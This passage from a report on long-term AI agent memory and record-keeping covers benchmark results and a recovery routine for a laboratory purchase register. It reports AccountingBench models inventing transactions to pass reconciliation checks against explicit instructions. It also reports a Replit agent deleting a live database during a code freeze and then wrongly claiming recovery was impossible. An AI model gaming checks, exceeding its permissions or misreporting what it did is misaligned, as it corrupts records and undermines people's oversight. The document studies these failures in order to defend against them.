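| Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | −5 | −4 |

The largest loss followed an upgrade, when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over the consolidating memory from its predecessor and the system lost another 64 per cent of the stored facts. Haiku 5.5 lost only 1 per cent when it managed its own notes, so it isn't generally bad at keeping them. Zhu and colleagues found that most rewriting systems moved towards the level that the new model reaches on its own, so a better model can lose more facts if it summarises more aggressively. The percentages are rough because results varied a lot between timelines.

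The other systems that use a model to write memory changed by at most 3 percentage points. Naive RAG has no memory-writing model to replace.

### Replacing one stage at a time

To find out where a wrong answer comes from, Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. The agent first answers as it normally would, with accuracy $A_1$. Next, software gives the model the relevant entries from the agent's own store, as a perfect search would, which gives accuracy $A_2$. Finally, software gives it the relevant passages from the original conversations, with accuracy $A_3$. The differences measure the errors at each stage:

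$$\text{retrieval} = A_2 - A_1, \qquad \text{writing} = A_3 - A_2, \qquad \text{use} = 1 - A_3.$$

Suppose the laboratory's agent answers 70 of 100 planted questions correctly, 85 with perfect retrieval and 98 with perfect evidence. The search then accounts for 15 errors, the stored entries for 13 and the model's use of the evidence for 2. The search would be the best thing to improve first, but improving it couldn't raise the score above 85.

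In one case from AgingBench, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. Another person, Alex, uses the app CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank.

Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS answered correctly when given perfect retrieval, so the fault was in their searches. Naive RAG's search had returned the statement that "it" integrates with StarlingBank, but not the lines showing that "it" was CoinWatch and that CoinWatch was Alex's app.

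Mem0, Summarize and Consolidating needed the original conversation to answer correctly. Mem0 had stored the StarlingBank fact without the name of the app, and nothing in its memory connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack. Consolidating had dropped both PennyTrack and ZephyrBank. A better search couldn't have helped these three systems, because their stored records were inadequate.

The laboratory can use the same test if the agent reports 500 grams for lot 00417 instead of 1,500:

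1. Give the model the register's entries for lots 00417 and 00471. If it now answers correctly, repair the search.
2. If it is still wrong, give it the two delivery notes. If it now answers correctly, repair the entry and look for others like it.
3. If it is still wrong, repair the way the model uses the evidence, for example by having code fill in the quantity.

Before attributing an error to the memory system, an auditor should confirm that the answer was available. *MemAudit* (2026) checks whether the conversation contained enough evidence for the memory system to recover the answer. If no document gives a storage temperature, for example, the agent can't be expected to know it.

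Zhu and colleagues use their results to identify the stage that likely needs repair, but don't claim to have separated the causes exactly. Giving the model only the relevant passages also makes its task easier than it is in practice. At session 50, GPT-6-luna misused the evidence in 2 per cent of cases when it saw only those passages, and in 20 per cent when the researchers mixed them with what it had found through Mem0.

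Other tests show more failures at this stage. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61 to 62 per cent of the errors made with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem came after the search had found the relevant memory. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which an agent with Mem0 could state a user's preference but didn't act on it. Some of these failures remained even when the researchers put a direct statement of the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", in the prompt. These tasks require more judgement than reporting a price, which may explain why the results differ from those of AgingBench.

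### What a single score hides

Two systems can answer the same share of questions correctly yet need different repairs, as HaluMem's separate scores for extraction, updating and answering showed. *MemOps* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by recording each change a system should make to its memory, including what triggered it, which fact it affects, and the old and new values.

The benchmark has 2,006 questions about 403 conversations in which users state, correct and withdraw information. The harder version scatters this material through unrelated conversations, for an average of about 61,000 tokens. The table compares four systems with almost the same overall accuracy on that version.

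| System | Correct answers | Answers supported by the required evidence | Reuse of withdrawn values | Correct answers about a sequence of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, full history | 79.4% | 82.3% | 12.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, full history | 79.0% | 80.6% | 26.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, full history | 79.0% | 58.4% | 12.8% | 41.5% |
| MemOS | 78.5% | 81.1% | 22.0% | 43.9% |

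The systems had similar results in the first column, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at following a sequence of changes and the worst at leaving out information the user had asked it to forget. Qwen often failed to support its answers with the right evidence.

The type of question can hide weaknesses just as much. On questions that asked the system to choose between similar values, Mem0 scored 93.8 per cent and MemOS 93.5 per cent. On questions about the order in which values had changed, they scored 8.5 and 43.9 per cent respectively. A laboratory that tested its agent only with questions like "Is the price €45.80 or €46.20?" would probably overestimate the agent.

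As with HaluMem, several of the researchers work for the maker of MemOS, so the comparison with Mem0 needs independent confirmation. GPT-4o also graded the operation-level measures. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their model judge was somewhat unstable, and give this as one reason DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored slightly higher on the harder version than the easier one.

### Why model judges miss small changes

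A model judge can easily overlook one wrong digit in a long, otherwise correct document. Laban and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's ratings of edited documents with scores from their own programs. In the harder cases, the ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Model judges also tended to overrate documents that looked similar to the original but contained serious errors.

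Judges can also miss errors in short answers. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports that the benchmark's model judge accepted up to 63 per cent of deliberately wrong answers. The answer key also had errors that affected the score in 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4 per cent). Small differences between memory systems on LoCoMo therefore mean little. A laboratory that plants its own questions should have a second person check the answers.

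If a weak judge catches only a share $s$ of the errors, the laboratory must also divide the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample by $s$. A judge that misses 63 per cent of errors has an $s$ of 0.37, so if it passed all 300 sampled entries, the laboratory could conclude only that the error rate was below about 2.7 per cent. Code should therefore compare prices and lot numbers field by field. A model judge may still help with prose such as a supplier's terms, provided the laboratory first measures what share of planted errors it catches.

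## Running the record system for months

The laboratory's agent keeps writing to the register between audits. Few people have published what happens to an agent's records over months of work, and the most relevant test is more than a year old.

### Closing a real company's books

In July 2025, Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers in New York, released AccountingBench, which gave models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. The models had to close the books every month, which means recording and categorising the transactions and making the ledger agree with outside records such as bank statements. Penrose compared the results with a certified public accountant's books. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per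 cent of the accountant's after the first month, but were later off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars. Lee's *AI In Accounting* reports that some models couldn't close even one month.

Members of the benchmark team explained the set-up in a Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. The ledger started with eight months of past transactions that the models could use as examples. The models could query the data and write their own Python tools. Each month began with a fresh context, and the models could look up their earlier decisions, so an overfull context window can't fully explain the decline.

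The team thinks the first month went well partly because the opening balances were clean. In later months, a model might find that its opening bank balance differed from the bank statement by more than $100,000. It would then do nothing or make one superficial pass through the data, and the next month would start from worse balances.

Some models also tried to pass the reconciliation checks by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones," according to Penrose's report as quoted by readers on frontpage. One agent struggling with sign errors wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference." The prompt explicitly told the models not to do this. According to the team, the instruction reduced the cheating at first, but the models eventually ignored it.

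This is a serious problem for a purchase register, because a false entry that makes the total match adds a second error and defeats the check that would have exposed the first. The harness can make false entries harder to add by rejecting any entry without its own source document. It can also keep the supplier's total out of the agent's context, so that the agent can't make up an entry to match it.

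AccountingBench covers only one company. Penrose also charted the most accurate of three runs for each model, so a typical run was probably worse. No one seems to have published a rerun with newer models.

### Newer models on accounting tasks

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. It tested nine models in July on 160 tasks such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting an average of 56.4 per cent of the criteria that accountants had written for each task. Muse Spark 1.1 fully completed 21.5 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, the highest share of any model, but no model completed more than 2.6 per cent in all eight. A laboratory can therefore infer little about the next attempt from one good result.

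Each task is set in a fictional company at a single month-end, so the benchmark can't show whether errors still build up from month to month. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes a model correctly noticing a discrepancy early in its work, then omitting or contradicting it in the final journal entry. This kind of failure could start such a build-up.

*FinBalance* (2026) tests for invented balances directly. Some of its document sets contain a deliberate contradiction, such as an invoice that doesn't match its total. To pass, the model must report the contradiction instead of producing a reconciled balance sheet. The laboratory could add a few cases like this to its own tests.

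### Out-of-date notes in simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for months. Each model saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history but could save notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which earned the most on average, wrote long daily summaries of sales and stock but never reread them. GPT-4o mini didn't use its note-taking tools noticeably more when given a smaller memory.

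The most common serious failure began when a supplier's email gave an expected arrival date and the agent assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. When it couldn't restock the machine, it often strayed from the task and never recovered. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then emailed the supplier every day with increasingly extreme demands for a refund. A purchase register should therefore store expected and actual deliveries as different kinds of event, and only a delivery note should create an actual delivery event.

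Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's memory filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory was full. Nine averages from early 2025 are weak evidence, but like the AccountingBench results, they suggest a larger context window wouldn't have solved the problem.

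Later business simulations are less informative about record keeping. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a benchmark that runs for a simulated year but scores only the final bank balance. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that similar benchmarks also judge agents mainly by how much money they make.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is an exception because it examined the agents' notes as well as their finances. The agents ran a simulated start-up for a year and could see only the last 20 turns of conversation, plus a scratchpad. Of the 12 models, the three most profitable wrote to the scratchpad between 2.7 and 10.6 times per 100 turns, while most of the others did so less than once. Better models might both earn more and take more notes, so this doesn't prove that the notes caused the profits.

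Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote often, at 4.6 times per 100 turns, but it lost money on average. Its notes still listed a balance of $152,000 when the company's real balance had fallen to −$3,000, even though the software displayed the real balance at the start of every turn. The agent didn't need to keep its own copy of that number, and the same is true of prices and stock levels in the laboratory's register.

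Claude Opus 4.6, which made the most money, kept its notes up to date and listed the clients it should avoid. In one run, it accepted a task from a client on that list anyway. The harness could have prevented this by checking the list before letting the agent accept a task.

### Eight months of one coding project

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) provides the best record of real use. Helwig, an independent researcher, had been developing simulation software with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, since January, and by the end of August the project had 633,446 lines of code. The memory system stores documents, transcripts and past decisions in a database. It relies on hooks, small programs that run automatically at fixed points, such as when a session starts or the user sends a message.

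On 2 July, Helwig began to log every run of every hook. By 30 August, the log had 78,933 runs, of which 85 failed, or about one in 930. All but one of these failures came in the first three weeks.

| Dates | Failures | Cause | What ended them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 July | 20 | Windows couldn't handle some characters in the transcripts | A standard text encoding everywhere |
| 2–6 July | 34 | A fault in the search index, and hooks competing for the database | A limit on the search query responsible |
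| 7–20 July | 13 | A hook tried to send a message to a program that had already closed | The hook now ignores this error and carries on |
| 15–17 July | 4 | Two captures stored the same passage at once | Unknown |
| 8 July–10 August | 14 | Invisible control characters broke the search | Cleaning the text first |

These causes are unrelated to how well a model reasons. The 13 failures with the closed program are the most relevant to a register, because each one stopped the software before it had stored the rest of a session. A register would then be missing entries.

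The log has a row for each run, including successful ones, so Helwig can also see when a hook has stopped running. Helwig reports that none of the 85 failures was silent, but limits this claim to the kinds of failure the system was designed to record. A hook that crashed before writing its row would go unnoticed until the next check found the row missing.

The 85 failures are software errors, so the failure rate doesn't measure the accuracy of the records. The study doesn't measure how often a stored note was wrong.

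### Eleven checks and a ranking of evidence

At the start of every session, the system runs eleven checks and prints one line, either confirming that all passed or giving the fault and how to fix it. Ordinary code determines every result, so the model never assesses its own memory. Most of the checks have an equivalent for the purchase register.

| What Helwig's system checks | Equivalent for the register |
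| --- | --- |
| How recently the software stored new material | Whether the register received entries on the last working day |
| Whether every hook ran and succeeded | Whether every nightly job ran and succeeded |
| How many captured items are waiting | How many delivery notes have no entry |
| Whether the index and memory files are intact | Whether every entry matches its checksum |
| Whether the start-up summary has changed since earlier sessions | Whether the stock list has changed since the last delivery |
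| Whether the search model responds, and if not, why | Whether a lookup finds a known lot |

The remaining checks cover parts that a register may not have, such as a map of how the project's code fits together.

When evidence conflicts, the project ranks running code and live output highest, followed by facts the agent has established in the current session, then documents and stored notes, and finally what the model learned in training. The agent should use facts from the current session without working them out again, but must check an old note before acting on it. Helwig needs both requirements because agents can trust their notes too little as well as too much. Early in the project, agents in three consecutive sessions proposed building a component that already existed, even though its design documents were in the context each time.

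A register needs a slightly different ranking from a running program, which is the final authority on what it does. A register can be wrong about what arrived in a box, so the delivery note and a count of the shelves should rank above it, and the agent's notes below it.

Helwig acknowledges the limits of this evidence, which comes from one project with one user and includes no comparison period without the memory system. Models and tools also improved during the eight months. The people who built the system reported on it, and the agent helped build and run it, extract the figures and draft the paper. Nobody measured the time spent maintaining the system.

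The hooks ran 2,121 times in ten days in August without a failure. At the average rate for the whole period, that many runs would produce only about two failures, so the result is weak evidence that the hooks had become more reliable. Helwig has published a plan to test the system with parts of it switched off for 14 days at a time.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a code freeze, when it had instructions not to change anything. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this "should never be possible".

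The agent could do this because the development environment had access to the live data. The code freeze was an instruction that the software didn't enforce. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the restoration from a backup and called the agent's claim a hallucination. The Stack quotes Replit's own description of the rollback feature as covering database changes. After a loss, the laboratory should therefore follow a tested, written recovery procedure rather than ask the agent what is recoverable.

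### A routine for the register

The laboratory can use ordinary database practice for most of its routine, but there is little published evidence on how well that practice works with agents.

**Permissions.** The agent's account can only read the register and add events to the log, and the agent has no password for the backups. Tests and experiments run on a separate copy of the database, under an account that can't reach the live database.

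**Backups.** Every night, a program under a different account copies the log, the source documents and the people's approvals to storage that the agent can't write to. The finished register is about 250,000 tokens, or roughly a megabyte of text, so 250 nightly copies of the entries would take up less than 250 megabytes. The laboratory can keep them all, which matters because an error may go unnoticed for months. The scanned documents take more space, but they don't change, so one protected copy and a spare are enough. Backups containing personal data need to be deleted sooner, or the data will remain in them after someone has asked for its deletion.

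**Restore drills.** Once a month, a person restores the latest backup and a random older one to an empty test machine, using only the written instructions. Code then compares the number of entries, the checksums and the monthly totals with those saved on the date of the backup. The person also records how long the restoration took. Helwig describes what can happen without such a test. The memory system's fallback search model produced lists of 768 numbers, but the index accepted only lists of 1,024, so the fallback could never have worked and only added about 18 seconds of loading time to each failure.

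**Model and prompt changes.** The laboratory should test every change before adopting it, because Zhu and colleagues found that even an upgrade can make a memory system lose facts. The new version can process three months of old paperwork, about 1,260 entries, on a test copy while code compares every field with the approved register, so a person needs to check only the differences. One month would be too short, since the best models in AccountingBench looked fine after the first month. The test should also include a few contradictory documents and repeat some of the paperwork several times. After the change, the laboratory runs the full audit again within a week and keeps the old version ready.

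**Alerts.** People soon ignore a warning that is usually irrelevant. One of Helwig's warnings originally appeared on about four in five messages in which someone wanted to build, investigate or decide something. After Helwig added stricter filters, the system showed warnings or reminders on only 3 of 14 such messages and on none of the 54 other messages. Helwig judged all three relevant, but two appeared on automatic messages that nobody would read.

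The register needs only four alerts, each with a definite response.

| Alert | What the person does |
| --- | --- |
| An entry has changed or disappeared without an approved correction | Keeps the agent stopped and compares the register with the last good backup |
| A total doesn't match the supplier's statement | Keeps the agent stopped and compares the two line by line |
| A nightly backup or check didn't run | Runs it by hand and finds the cause |
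| A document has waited more than one working day for an entry | Opens it and decides what to record |

Everything else goes into a weekly report. If the alert program fails, it can't send an alert, so it should also send one line every morning confirming that the checks passed. A morning without that line counts as an alert.

**Stopping the agent.** The harness automatically removes the agent's permission to write as soon as either of the first two alerts appears or the agent tries something its account doesn't allow. Stopping early does little harm because new documents wait in a queue. Letting the agent continue is riskier. In AccountingBench, wrong balances in one month led to more errors in the next.

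### The day a total fails to reconcile

On 2 June, a supplier's statement for May comes to €4,364.60, but the register's total is €4,318.40. The €46.20 difference happens to be the price of one bottle of ethanol. An agent under pressure to make the accounts balance could add a bottle to the register, and the totals would match.

The laboratory does this instead:

1. **Stop the writing.** The harness removes the agent's write permission. It continues to log new delivery notes, and adds a warning to any answer about this supplier.
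2. **Save the evidence.** A person copies the register and the log as they are, before anyone tries to repair them.
3. **Check for overwritten entries.** Code compares every entry with its checksum. They all match, so the wrong value was wrong from the start, and restoring a backup wouldn't help.
4. **Find the line.** Code compares the register with the statement line by line. The register has 14 bottles of acetone at €48.50, or €679.00, while the statement has them at €51.80, or €725.20. This accounts for the whole difference.
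5. **Find the cause.** The delivery note gave no price, so the agent took one from its notes on the supplier. A letter from 20 April had raised the price from 1 May, but the agent never recorded it. The harness's list of unprocessed documents covered only delivery notes.
6. **Look for similar errors.** Code lists every other letter without an entry and every price that came from the agent's notes. A person checks them against the documents.
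7. **Correct the register.** The person approves one event that records the new acetone price from 1 May and another that corrects the 14 bottles. Both link to the letter. Code rebuilds the totals, and the supplier's May total is now €4,364.60.
8. **Restart the agent.** The laboratory adds letters to the list of unprocessed documents and stops the agent from taking prices from its notes. The agent passes a test on the same paperwork in a copy of the register, gets its permission back and works through the queue.

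If the agent had added the bottle of ethanol, the stock list would have included a bottle that didn't exist. The acetone price would still have been out of date, and June's total would have been wrong by another €3.30 for every bottle.

The laboratory can correct individual entries if it can list the affected ones. If it can't, it should rebuild the register. Suppose that in step 3, code finds 60 changed entries and damage to the log itself. A person then finds the newest backup in which every checksum matches, which is five working days old, and restores it to a new database. The damaged database stays untouched for the investigation.

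A person has to re-enter the 100 entries from those five days using the source documents. At two minutes each, this takes about three hours and 20 minutes. Corrections that staff approved that week also have to go back in, which is why the nightly backup includes the approvals. If the newest good backup were a month old, there would be 420 entries to redo, which would take 14 hours.

Before anyone relies on the rebuilt register, code reconciles all its totals and a person checks a sample against the documents. The agent shouldn't get its write permission back until someone finds out how the entries changed, because the same fault could damage the new register the following night. Until then, staff can enter each day's purchases by hand.
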